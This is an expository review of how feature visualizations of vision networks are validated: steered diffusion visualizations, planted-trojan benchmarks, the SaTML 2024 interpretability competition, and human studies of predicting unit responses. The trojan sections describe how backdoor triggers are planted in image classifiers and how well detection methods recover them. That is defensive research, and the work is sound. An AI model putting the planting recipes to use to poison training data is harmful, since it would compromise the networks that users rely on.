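1. Find the denoising steps at which the feature is most often among the 20 most active.
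2. Generate an image while steering, which means artificially turning up the feature in the layer's activations.
3. Starting from that image in the model's compressed code, run 100 steps of gradient ascent to raise the feature's activation.
4. Decode the result into a picture.

Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction $d$ to the layer's activations $F$:

$$F \leftarrow F + \gamma\, a_{\max}\, d$$

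where $a_{\max}$ is the feature's highest activation on the training images. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 500 for these features, after trying values from 1 to 1,000 and comparing the images by eye. They wanted the start to contain a recognizable structure without forcing the search to reproduce it.

When the researchers began from random noise, all six features they tested produced only noise. Every readable picture therefore depends partly on its starting image. This result alone doesn't show whether the starting image supplied the content or just kept the search from ending in noise.

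Feature 9984 is the best evidence that the search can supply content. Its visualizations showed strokes running from top left to bottom right across several seeds and denoising steps, but the steered images had no consistent diagonal structure. The strongest visualization reached an activation of 10.6, compared with a maximum between 3 and 4 in normal operation. The dataset examples had little in common except a composition along the same diagonal.

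Feature 10331 gave mixed results. At two of its three most active denoising steps, the visualizations showed a human figure, although steering had mostly produced uniform grey-blue images. At the other step, the visualizations were plain and resembled the starting image, and the activation reached only 1.8, compared with 6.7 for the picture that activated the feature most. The search apparently stayed close to its starting point. With a more detailed starting image, the same failure could have produced a convincing picture that had little to do with what activates the feature.

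Feature 27 may be such a case. Strong steering produced a clear image of flowers, and the visualizations that started from a steered image showed faded flowers. The feature may well respond to flowers, but the faded flowers could also be left over from the starting image.

The random seed can also contribute content. While testing weaker steering on individual channels of the same layer, the researchers noticed a house-like shape, but they correctly dismissed it because it also appeared for unrelated channels with the same seed. This comparison would be an easy routine control, since anything that unrelated units share under one seed probably doesn't come from any of them.

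Comparing a steered start with random noise does not show whether steering *this feature* helps, because the two starts also differ in how natural they look. The missing comparison is with an ordinary image generated by the same model from the same seed, without steering. The paper describes the steered images for feature 9984 as resembling generic generations, so an ordinary image might work just as well. If it did, researchers could drop the steering and avoid the doubts it raises. Another test would be to swap the starts of two features. If feature 10331 still produced human figures from the start made for feature 9984, the figures would not depend on feature 10331's own steered image.

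The researchers evaluated their pictures qualitatively, on the grounds that no accepted metric for human interpretability exists. They also chose settings by how good the pictures looked, and for one setting they reported the better of two versions for each feature. But testing faithfulness doesn't require such a metric. For example, the visualizations of feature 9984 suggest that it responds to one diagonal. If it does, mirroring its dataset examples from left to right should lower the activation, because mirroring reverses the diagonal and leaves the objects otherwise unchanged.

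## Tests on networks with planted faults

The controls in the diffusion studies can show that a generator or a starting image supplied part of a picture, but not what a correct picture would have contained, because nobody knows everything the unit responds to. Some researchers therefore deliberately train a fault into a network, visualize the network as if they did not know about the fault, and compare the pictures with what they planted.

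The most common planted fault is a trojan, also called a backdoor. The experimenter picks a trigger, such as a smiley-face sticker, and a target class, such as "bullfrog". They paste the sticker onto a small share of the training photographs, relabel those photographs "bullfrog", and train the network on the full set. They then paste the sticker onto photographs that were not used in training and count how many the network classifies as bullfrogs. A high count shows, without relying on any visualization, that adding the sticker causes the output, so the trigger can serve as ground truth.

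However, a planted trigger establishes only one cause of an output's activation. Bullfrogs still activate the "bullfrog" output, and other things that nobody planted may activate it too. A visualization that shows a bullfrog and no sticker is accurate but incomplete. A planted trigger therefore mainly tests coverage, meaning whether a set of pictures includes a facet that the experimenter knows is there.

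### Telling faulty networks from normal ones

A visualization method should at least produce different pictures for networks that behave differently. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this on 24 faulty and 12 normal ResNet-50 classifiers. The normal networks differed only in the random seed used for training.

Ten of the faulty networks had what Denain and Steinhardt call stark anomalies, most of which clearly lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. Three of these were trained on photographs covered in random noise, six on photographs altered to fool the network, and one on photographs repainted in other styles. The other 14 networks had subtle anomalies, which mostly change behaviour on particular inputs. Six contained backdoors. Four were trained on photographs, some or all of which had the number of the correct class printed in the corner. Three were trained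 without any examples of one class, and one was trained on photographs with blurred faces.

Four of the five methods in the test produce heatmaps. The fifth, Caricatures, is a form of feature visualization. It takes a photograph $x$, records the activations $f_\ell(x)$ of layer $\ell$, and synthesizes an image that pushes the layer in the same direction:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x'}\ f_\ell(x') \cdot f_\ell(x)$$

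The unit is a direction in activation space determined by the photograph. The search used the standard image priors of a public visualization library.

Denain and Steinhardt compared the pictures by computer. Let $z$ be the picture from the network under test, $z_1,\dots,z_n$ the pictures from the normal networks for the same photograph, and $d$ a measure of how different two images look. The anomaly score is

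$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

A score of 2 means that the picture differs from the normal ones twice as much as the normal ones differ from each other. For $d$ they used LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in another network and agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity. They averaged the score over 50 ordinary photographs and, for Caricatures, over seven layers. A method counted as detecting a faulty network if that network's average score was higher than that of each of the 12 normal networks.

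| Anomaly | Networks | Detected by Caricatures | Detected by each heatmap method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in training | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Photographs altered to fool the network | 6 | 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Repainted photographs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 6 | 1 to 4 |
| Printed class number | 4 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Caricatures detected 17 of the 24 networks, more than any heatmap method. But when Denain and Steinhardt computed LPIPS with a different network, Caricatures fell behind at least one heatmap method.

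In a second test, Denain and Steinhardt checked whether the pictures help identify the inputs that cause the abnormal behavior. For each subtle anomaly, they took 40 normal photographs and 40 that the faulty network handles abnormally, for example because they contain the backdoor trigger. They then measured how often a random abnormal photograph gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50 percent, and with samples this small, results from 40 to 60 percent are indistinguishable from guessing. More than half of the results fell in that range. The heatmaps scored at least 94 percent on backdoor triggers. Caricatures of the deepest of the seven layers scored 69 to 93 percent, and those of the other six layers scored 37 to 80 percent.

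Together, the two tests suggest that the detections in the table's backdoor row show that a network was changed but don't identify the backdoor. A backdoor is dormant on ordinary photographs, so a faithful picture of how the network handles them need not look abnormal. Consistent with this, caricatures of the deepest layer detected none of the six backdoored networks on ordinary photographs, but they usually became abnormal when the trigger was present. The detections came from earlier layers, which mostly failed to recognize the trigger. Those layers had probably changed as a side effect of training on so many altered images, since three of the six networks had the trigger in 30 to 50 percent of their training photographs.

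Denain and Steinhardt designed the tests to be easy, so failing one is strong evidence that a method isn't sensitive enough, though passing proves little. They also offer another explanation for one of the failures, which is that removing a class may barely affect the features a network learns because other classes share most of them. If so, faithful pictures of the inner layers would look normal, and the fault would lie in the class outputs, which Caricatures does not visualize. So we can know that a network is faulty without knowing which of its units a faithful method should draw differently.

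### Naming the trigger from the pictures

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) set a harder task, where people had to identify the trigger from the pictures. The team planted 12 trojans in one ResNet-50 by training it for two more passes through ImageNet, which lowered its accuracy on clean photographs by 2.9 percentage points.

| Type | Triggers and the class each produces | Success rate |
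|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji → bullfrog; clownfish → albatross; green star on a wallet → orangutan; strawberry on a red wolf → goose | 92 to 98% |
| Style | Jaguar → vizsla; elephant skin → ice cream; jellybeans on a piggy bank → ruler; wood grain on a ladle → capuchin | 82 to 100% |
| Natural feature | Fork → cicada; apple → bucket; sandwich → cellphone; donut → spoonbill | 31 to 43% |

For a patch trojan, the team pasted a small picture at a random position in one of every 3,000 training photographs. They blurred its edges so that the network could not simply learn to detect a sharp border. For a style trojan, they repainted the same share of photographs in the colours and texture of the trigger. For a natural-feature trojan, they used a detector to find photographs that already contained an object such as a fork, and relabelled about one photograph in 1,500 without editing any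 pixels.

Four of the triggers each work on only one kind of photograph. The green star makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan but has no effect on images of anything else. The team ensured this by also adding the star to other photographs without changing their labels.

The nine methods fall into four groups:

- **Feature visualization**, in four versions. Two maximized the output of the target class. The other two visualized the ten neurons in the next-to-last layer that raised the target output most when the team doubled their activations. For each, the team described the image either by its spatial frequencies, as in the 2017 recipe, or with a CPPN, a small network that computes the colour at each position.
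- **Patches made from pixels.** An adversarial patch is a small image optimized to produce the target class wherever someone pastes it on a photograph. TABOR, a method for reconstructing trojan triggers, adds penalties on the size of the pattern.
- **Patches made by a generator.** These are called robust feature-level adversaries. One version adjusts the internal activations of BigGAN, a large image generator, and the other retrains the generator itself.
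- **Real photographs.** SNAFUE first makes patches with a generator, then searches about 265,000 real images for the ones that produce the most similar activations in the network, and keeps those that work best when pasted in.

Every method produced its images by optimization, except for SNAFUE's final search. For each method, the team kept the ten visualizations that scored best on the objective, so nobody selected them by appearance. The team then ran ten surveys, one for each of the nine methods and one showing the output of all nine, with 100 different participants in each. For every trojan, participants picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

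The next table gives the average percentage of correct answers for each type of trigger, calculated from the published scores for the individual trojans.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Inner neurons, frequencies | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Target output, frequencies | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
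| Target output, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Generator, adjusted activations | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Generator, retrained | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

People averaged less than 50 percent correct answers with every method, and no method helped them identify style triggers in general. Showing them the visualizations from all methods at once produced the highest score, but it was not significantly higher than the score for the best single method. When Casper and colleagues had CLIP answer the questions instead of people, its best average was only 21 percent.

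Pictures of inner neurons did no better than pictures of the target output, and with a CPPN they did worse. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network detects a trigger through patterns across many neurons, and that individual neurons add distractions. The results may also have depended on how they selected the neurons, which was by doubling activations on validation photographs that contained no pasted patches or repainted scenes. Doubling an activation of zero has no effect, so a neuron that fires only for the green star would not have been selected.

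Heatmaps did poorly at the easier task of marking a patch in a photograph that contained it. Of 16 attribution methods, only one, which covers parts of the image in turn, consistently beat a simple edge detector. This is compatible with the heatmaps' success in Denain and Steinhardt's test, because a heatmap can change noticeably when a trigger appears and still highlight mostly the wrong pixels.

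### How the prior affected the scores

Two pairs of methods come close to isolating the effect of the prior. The first pair visualizes the target output with frequencies and with a CPPN. Both methods used the same unit, network and objective, and differed only in how they described the image. Their averages were 12 and 37 percent respectively, and for the smiley emoji they were 12 and 97 percent. A CPPN starts with random weights, which the search adjusts until the picture activates the unit, so it hasn't learned anything from photographs. It favours smooth, connected shapes over fine texture, and that alone was enough to make some triggers recognizable.

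Negative results can also mislead. Someone who used only the 2017 recipe might have concluded that the network had no trojans, or that activation maximization can't find them, even though the trigger could be recovered from the same output.

The second pair is the adversarial patch, which adjusts pixels, and the patch made by adjusting BigGAN's activations, which works through a learned prior. Both methods optimize a patch pasted onto photographs under random transformations. On patch trojans they scored almost the same, 48 and 51 percent. On natural features the generator scored 80 percent and the pixel method 25, and for sandwiches the scores were 99 and 3. The generator's prior was well suited to these triggers because BigGAN learned from ImageNet. The team chose natural features that are not ImageNet classes, but ImageNet does include cheeseburgers, bagels and Granny Smith apples.

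The averages are uncertain because there are only 12 trojans. If we treat these as a sample of possible trojans, the CPPN's advantage over frequencies is 26 points with a standard error of about 11, and the generator's advantage over the pixel patch is 17 points with a standard error of about 12. The generator's advantage could easily be due to chance in which triggers were chosen.

The pattern across trigger types is more persuasive. On natural features, the four methods that adjust pixels or frequencies directly averaged 13 percent, and the five that use a CPPN, a generator or real photographs averaged 61 percent. On style triggers the order reversed, with the first group averaging 19 percent and the second 10 percent. The team helped TABOR, which had the highest style score, by relaxing its penalties for style triggers so that the pattern could cover the whole image. Still, a prior that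 favours objects should be bad at showing an overall texture, and these scores fit that expectation.

How easily people identified a trigger depended on whether the method could draw it in a form they recognize, not on how strong the trigger was. Style triggers worked on 82 to 100 percent of photographs, but people rarely identified them. Natural features worked on fewer than half and were the easiest to find with a generator. A strong prior can therefore help reveal the real trigger, provided that the prior allows images that show it.

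Feature visualizations may sometimes do worse than leave people guessing. None of the 100 participants who saw the CPPN pictures of the "ice cream" output picked elephant skin. If they had guessed evenly among the eight options, the chance of this would be about one in 600,000. The pictures may have led them to other answers, but people who have no idea also don't guess evenly. Wood grain got 3 percent or less of the answers with six of the nine methods, so it may just have been an unattractive option. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing another group pictures of the same class outputs from the network *before* the trojans were planted. This would also measure how many correct answers people give without any help from the trojan.

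A search with a strong prior can miss a trigger even when its generator can draw it. The two generator methods both used BigGAN, but one scored 98 percent on the fork and the other scored 1 percent. The retrained generator did better on strawberries, with 69 percent against 10. An object's absence from a visualization is therefore weak evidence that the unit ignores it, even when another search with the same generator has drawn that object.

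### The 2024 competition

The benchmark became a public competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants could submit pictures or captions for the 12 known trojans, and 100 new participants would judge these submissions in the same way. Entrants could also try to find four more natural-feature trojans whose triggers the organizers kept secret. In *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, the organizers advised entrants that strongly constrained pictures would probably work well because people can interpret all the triggers. They therefore expected this test to favour strong priors.

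Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe four new methods:

- **RFLA-Gen2**, by Yun and colleagues, retrains BigGAN to produce patches that cause the target class, with a penalty for resembling that class. It also looks for classes that the trojaned network confuses with the target more than a clean network does.
- **FEUD**, by Moore and colleagues, reconstructs a rough trigger by gradient search, has CLIP describe it in words, and gives both the image and the description to a diffusion model to produce a clearer picture.
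- **TextCAVs**, by Nicolson, draws nothing. It converts words into directions in the network's activation space and measures how strongly each direction raises the target output. It then lists the words to which the trojaned network is much more sensitive than a clean one.
- **Prototype Generation**, by Tagade and Rumbelow, adjusts pixels directly under very weak priors. Its developers wanted to avoid details that look sensible but may not represent what the network has learned.

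MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists RFLA-Gen2 first, with a result that beat the previous record of 49 percent. FEUD and TextCAVs follow, and Prototype Generation, the method designed with the most emphasis on weak priors, is last.

Part of the reason may be that the unit also responds to features other than the trojan. Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximizing the class output tended to bring up the ordinary features of the class and obscure the trojan. They switched to an objective that matches the direction of the output instead of its size, but the problem remained. A picture of the "cicada" output that shows a cicada is faithful, but it counts as a failure in this test. RFLA-Gen2 and FEUD avoid the problem by penalizing any resemblance to the target class. That makes sense for finding trojans, but the resulting pictures leave out, by design, much of what the unit responds to.

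The secret trojans were a stricter test in one respect, because entrants had to come up with the answer themselves. They knew the target class and knew that the trigger was an object.

| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
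| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

These triggers worked on only 18 to 40 percent of photographs, but two entries still found all four. The weak prior did much better here than in the survey, matching the diffusion method with three correct guesses out of four. The entrants were experts who could examine their own pictures at length, so they may have recognized objects that survey participants missed.

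Some answers marked wrong may correctly describe the network, because the answer key lists only what the organizers planted. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves often appear beside punching bags, so either could activate the target output without having been planted. Pasting boxing gloves onto photographs and measuring the "punching bag" output would show whether the gloves activate it.

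The diffusion entry's results can also be fluent but miss the trigger. In Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024), FEUD's caption for the donut trojan is correct, but its equally fluent caption for the apple trojan describes someone holding "a blue and green object", which would not lead a reader to an apple. The diffusion model uses the caption to refine the picture, so a captioning error can appear clearly in the final image.

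Style triggers remained unsolved. Casper and colleagues say in the competition report that the triggers are either very hard to interpret with current techniques or too difficult for survey participants to recognize.

### How far the results carry over

Planted faults are probably easier to find than accidental ones. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong association between trigger and output, and conclude that ordinary debugging may be much harder. RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs also had a clean network for comparison. Someone inspecting a network for unknown faults usually has no clean version to compare it with and doesn't know which class output to suspect.

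The team also chose trigger objects that the general public could recognize and name. This is sensible in a survey, but it favours any method that turns what it finds into a familiar object. A network may equally rely on a kind of lighting or a faint texture. The style trojans are the closest to such cases, and methods with learned priors scored at about the level of guessing on them. TextCAVs, which produces a list of words, could match the best pictures on the secret trojans only because those triggers could be named.

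Multiple choice gives credit for a hint. If a picture allows people to rule out six of the eight options, guessing between the other two gives a score of 50 percent, higher than any single method's average. A Christmas tree would have been enough to pick "potted plant" from a list with no other plants on it. Suppose instead that each participant either recognizes the trigger or guesses evenly. A score $s$ then means that a share

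$$k = \frac{8s - 1}{7}$$

recognized it, and the best single method's 47 percent becomes about 40.

A correct answer also shows only that the trigger was recognizable somewhere in the picture. It doesn't show that the rest of the picture is right, which is the main concern with learned priors. FEUD's caption for the fork trojan mentions a fork on a plate. The plate could have come from CLIP, whose description then guided the diffusion model, or from the network. The team planted this trojan by relabelling photographs that already contained forks, presumably often next to plates and food, so the network may have learned to associate plates with cicadas too. For natural features, where generators had their clearest advantage, knowing the planted trigger therefore isn't enough to determine whether a detail like the plate belongs in the picture.

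Patch trojans are better suited to testing whether the prior added something to a visualization. The team pasted a patch at random positions in many kinds of photographs, so its surroundings carried little information about the label. If a generator kept drawing a clownfish among sea anemones, the experimenter could paste anemones alone onto photographs and see whether the "albatross" output rose. If it did not, the anemones came from the prior. The survey questions covered only the trigger, so they didn't measure such additions.

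They didn't measure false alarms either, since every question involved a trojan. A generator produces a recognizable image for nearly any unit, so an auditor would want to know how often it suggests a trigger in a network that has none. Denain and Steinhardt's threshold provides such a check for Caricatures, because a normal network trained with a new seed would exceed all 12 others by chance about one time in 13.

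A clean network is hard to define, however. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a research programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The programme tested ways of detecting trojans in trained networks. Arguably the most successful was trigger inversion, which works backwards from the network to a trigger, much as TABOR does. The researchers also found "natural trojans", shortcuts that networks had learned from untampered data and that an attacker could exploit in the same way. In one exploratory analysis, a classifier performed very differently on images of military facilities taken between 8 and 9 in the morning than on those taken at other times. If a method correctly draws such a shortcut, a benchmark built on planted faults will still record a false alarm. Reese and colleagues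 propose checking whether detectors raise more false alarms on networks with more natural trojans.

All of the trigger surveys concern class outputs. They credited pictures of inner neurons only for revealing a trigger of the target class, so a picture could be perfectly faithful to its own neuron and still score zero. A method that reliably reveals triggers might also draw inner neurons badly. Testing how well a method draws inner neurons would require an inner unit whose function the experimenter had fixed in advance, for example by setting its weights by hand, as *Zoom In* did for curve detectors.

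## Experiments on whether people can predict a unit's response

Experimenters can test a hidden unit's feature visualizations without building a unit whose function is known in advance. They can show people the visualizations, ask them to predict the unit's responses to new photographs, and check the predictions by running those photographs through the network and measuring the unit's activation. A group based in Tübingen has done this in a series of studies since 2020.

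### The forced-choice design

In each trial, the participant sees two new photographs, called query images, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly. Reference images beside them, either synthesized or taken from a dataset, show what the unit responds to. Most of the studies also include reference images that push the activation as low as possible. The participant decides which query image belongs with the strongly activating references. The task requires no knowledge of neural networks. The experimenters told lay participants that the references were a computer program's "favorite images" and asked which query would be another favorite.

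Guessing gives 50 percent correct answers. With two options instead of eight, the correction for guessing turns a score $s$ into a share $2s - 1$ of trials in which participants knew the answer. Some questions may also be answerable from the query images alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore defines the usefulness of an explanation as a difference:

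$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

These experiments measure how much the pictures help people predict the unit's response, not whether each element of the pictures activates it. For the mower unit that ignores grass, a participant who looks only for grass will choose correctly nearly every time, because the query images that strongly activate the unit will mostly show mowers on lawns, and those that weakly activate it will mostly show neither. If an image prior adds a lawn to the synthesized mower, participants' scores may rise although the picture has become less faithful.

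### Photographs against synthesized images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first of these experiments on GoogLeNet. Each unit was a whole channel, with its activation averaged over all positions in the image. Ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels. The team picked 36 of these at random from across the network and nine because they looked interpretable. In some trials, participants saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images made with the 2017 recipe and its diversity term. In others, they saw the same number of photographs or no references.

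Participants answered correctly in 82 percent of trials with synthesized images and 92 percent with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to chance. If participants guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in 64 percent of trials with synthesized images and 84 percent with photographs. When they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and chose the highest of three confidence levels much more often. The team had included photographs as a simple baseline and did not expect them to help more than synthesized images.

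A second experiment tested 23 people, 13 of them without expertise, on 80 other channels. With the same arrangement of 18 references, participants scored 91 percent with photographs, almost the same as before, but only 72 percent with synthesized images, compared with the much-quoted 82 percent in the first experiment. The nine hand-picked channels in the first experiment can't explain the whole difference, because even if participants had scored perfectly on those nine, they would have averaged about 78 percent on the other 36. When participants saw just one strongly activating reference, as readers of many publications do, they scored 64 percent with a synthesized image and 73 percent with a photograph.

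Participants disagreed about whether the synthesized images made sense. They rated how intuitively the images explained a set of strongly activating photographs, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the ratings averaged near zero. A few said the images were exhausting to understand. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised when participants found the right answer and could not tell how the participants had done it, so we can't infer from a high score what people noticed in the images.

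All these scores depend on easy query images. The team ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by how strongly they activated each channel. In trials with nine references of each kind, the weak query came from the bottom 20 and the strong query from those ranked 91st to 110th, so the questions about each channel drew on only 40 photographs. The team chose these extremes to estimate the best performance that the pictures could support, and warned that the result might not hold for less extreme photographs.

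### Covering part of a photograph

If synthesis isolates the causes of an activation, as Olah and colleagues argued, someone who has seen a synthesized image should be able to predict what happens when a patch hides part of a photograph. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this as follows:

1. Take one of the photographs that activate a unit most strongly.
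2. Try a square patch at every position, filled with the average colour of the pixels it hides, and measure the activation each time.
3. Keep two copies of the photograph, one with the patch where it leaves the activation highest and one where it leaves it lowest.
4. Show both copies to a participant, along with nine reference images, and ask which copy activates the unit more.

For a unit that responds to dog heads, one copy might hide the head and the other a piece of the background.

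The team tested 18 channels of GoogLeNet with five groups of 50 online participants. One group saw synthesized reference images, one saw photographs, one saw a mixture of the two, and one saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that activated the unit most. The fifth group saw no references. Participants who saw synthesized images were right 68 percent of the time according to the paper's summary, or 67 percent according to its results section. The other three groups with references scored 66 to 67 percent, and the group without references scored 60 percent. Only the group without references differed significantly from the others.

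Synthesized images therefore helped by seven or eight points, but no more than photographs did. The margins of error were three to five points, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage for synthesis. The result is evidence against a large advantage, at least for people looking at these images.

Participants could also have done nearly as well without understanding the unit. Three of the researchers marked which copy hid less of the main object in the photograph. Always choosing that copy, and guessing when no object stood out, gave the right answer in 63 percent of trials. Using their majority vote raised this to 70 percent, more than any group of participants achieved. However, a majority vote cancels individual mistakes, and the participants answered alone.

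The blurred photographs make the result harder to interpret. The team chose the sharp patch in each one by measuring activations, so these references showed directly which part of the photograph drove the unit, yet they helped no more than ordinary photographs. Either people cannot make much use of such information, or something else about the task kept scores low. Zimmermann and colleagues answered the questions themselves to check the participants' effort, and scored only one to six points higher. The experiment is good evidence that synthesized images do not give people a better causal understanding in this task, but weaker evidence that the images lack causal information.

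The size of the patch also limits which causes can be separated with this task. The patch is 90 by 90 pixels, about 16 percent of the image. A patch that hides a dog's eyes will usually hide the surrounding fur too, so the task could not have shown whether unit 143 responds to eyes or fur.

Participants' accuracy varied much more between units than between kinds of reference. They found one channel, which apparently responded to yellow and black, easy with every kind of reference, but they scored below chance on another. They tended to do better when the two patches affected the activation very differently, which suggests that some errors came from questions where the two effects were similar.

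### Less extreme photographs and other networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the original task to test whether units are easier to predict in larger networks or in networks trained on more images. They compared nine classifiers, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, including some pre-trained on 400 million images. About 30 participants answered for each of the 767 units.

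With photographs as references, people scored about 80 percent on every network. Units in newer networks were no easier to predict than those in GoogLeNet, and units in the most recent architectures were somewhat harder. Synthesized images helped less than photographs on every network where the team tested them. The team left vision transformers out of this comparison because it found no synthesis method it could justify for them. With synthesized images, people scored significantly higher on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than on an ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the idea that networks with fewer adversarial patterns need less help from a prior. Photographs were still far more helpful than synthesized images on the adversarially trained network.

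The most important result came when the team replaced the most extreme query photographs, for two versions of ResNet-50, with ones that still activate the unit more than 99 percent of photographs do. Scores fell sharply with photographs as references, and fell close to chance with synthesized images. The team did not test synthesized images with harder queries.

People's success in the original task is therefore weak evidence that they can predict the rest of a unit's behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder questions might be unfair because a unit could behave differently at lower activations. They found that activations had a smooth distribution with only one peak, and concluded that the queries probably involved the same kind of behaviour. But a smooth distribution doesn't show that high and lower activations have the same cause. The neuron that responded to snow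 at high activations and dog-like animals at lower ones could also have a smooth distribution.

The study also shows that a synthesized image can strongly activate its unit without helping people much to predict the unit's responses. The 2017 settings did not work well on other networks, so the team tuned the diversity term separately for each unit, looking for the strongest diversity at which the images still activated the unit at least as much as any photograph in the dataset. People could still barely use the resulting images to predict responses at the 99th percentile. The tuning may itself have made the images less useful, since a strong diversity term can add unrelated details.

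### An automated substitute for participants

Testing every unit of GoogLeNet on people would take more than 200,000 answers and cost around 25,000 dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a measure of how alike two images look that its developers had tuned to human judgements. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a query image $q$ and a set of references $E$. The program computes how much more a query resembles the strongly activating references $E^+$ than the weakly activating ones $E^-$:

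$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

It then compares the strong query $q^+$ with the weak query $q^-$ and turns the difference into a probability of answering correctly:

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)}{\tau}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when the two queries match the references equally well. The constant $\tau$ sets how confident the program is. A unit's machine interpretability score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials. (The paper multiplies by its constant, 0.16, instead of dividing. Since these similarities cannot exceed 1, that would keep every score below 0.66, but the paper reports scores of 0.99, so the constant presumably belongs in the denominator.)

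With photographs as references, the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human scores for individual units. Each human score is uncertain because it rests on only about 30 answers, and the team estimated that even an ideal measure would reach only about 0.82. When scores were averaged over each network, the correlation was 0.98, but this is a much easier test. LPIPS, the older similarity measure that Denain and Steinhardt used on faulty networks, also reached 0.98 for networks but only about 0.50 for units.

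The team then made predictions about units that nobody had tested. They took the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in GoogLeNet and in a ResNet-50, and recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the units the program had scored highest and worst on those it had scored lowest, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation between the program's scores and people's performance was 0.85, though choosing units from both ends of the scale tends to increase a correlation.

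For synthesized images, Zimmermann and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between machine and human scores averaged over networks. They don't report one for individual units, so machine scores are much better established as a substitute for human scores on photographs. There is not yet enough evidence to rely on them to decide which synthesized images are useful.

DreamSim can substitute for people in this task even though it only compares images. It has no access to the network under study and no information about what causes an activation. Its close agreement with people shows that a unit's score depends largely on how much its strongly activating photographs look alike. People may use a more sophisticated method, but the task doesn't require one.

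The scores for an untrained ResNet-50 were already above chance. Judging by the references, its units seemed to respond strongly to colour. The average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training photographs, then declined for the rest of training as the network became more accurate. A unit can therefore be easy to predict because it does something simple, so a high score is little evidence that the network has learned anything useful.

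The program scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet was the most interpretable by this measure, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.54). *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) used other computed measures of how clear and similar a unit's dataset examples look. It reports that vision transformers and smaller, less accurate convolutional networks are usually *less* interpretable. Both studies could be right, because they define interpretability differently and cover different networks, but neither pattern should be treated as a general rule.

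### Objections to the comparison

The query images in all these experiments were photographs, which might give photographs an unfair advantage as references. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want explanations of how units behave on natural inputs. This justifies the choice of queries, but it doesn't explain why photographs worked better as references. They may have shown more clearly what makes the unit respond, or they may just have shared more background with the queries, such as the grass under a mower.

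The occlusion experiment offers some evidence that photographs help people because they share surroundings with the query images. Both query images were copies of the same photograph, so matching the overall scene could not help much in choosing between them, and the advantage of photographs disappeared. However, all the scores in that experiment were low, which could have hidden a real advantage. The automated scores fit the same explanation, with networks averaging between 0.80 and 0.91 with photographs but only about 0.55 to 0.7 with synthesized images. DreamSim compares appearances, and synthesized images look different enough from photographs to produce such a gap.

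A fairer comparison would use queries that separate the suspected cause from its usual surroundings, such as a mower in a showroom and a lawn without a mower. The experimenter could select such pairs by measuring the unit's activation, without deciding in advance what the unit should detect.

Another objection, which Borowski and colleagues acknowledge, is that the group tested essentially one synthesis method, the 2017 recipe. The choice of method could matter a great deal, as it did in the trojan surveys. The developers of MACO and VITAL have since run human studies of their own methods. The clarity ratings that *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* reports for its diffusion-based pictures came from a pilot study in which four people and two AI models described what sets of four images had in common, without knowing which method had made them. The people and both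 models also scored these pictures above DiffExplainer's.

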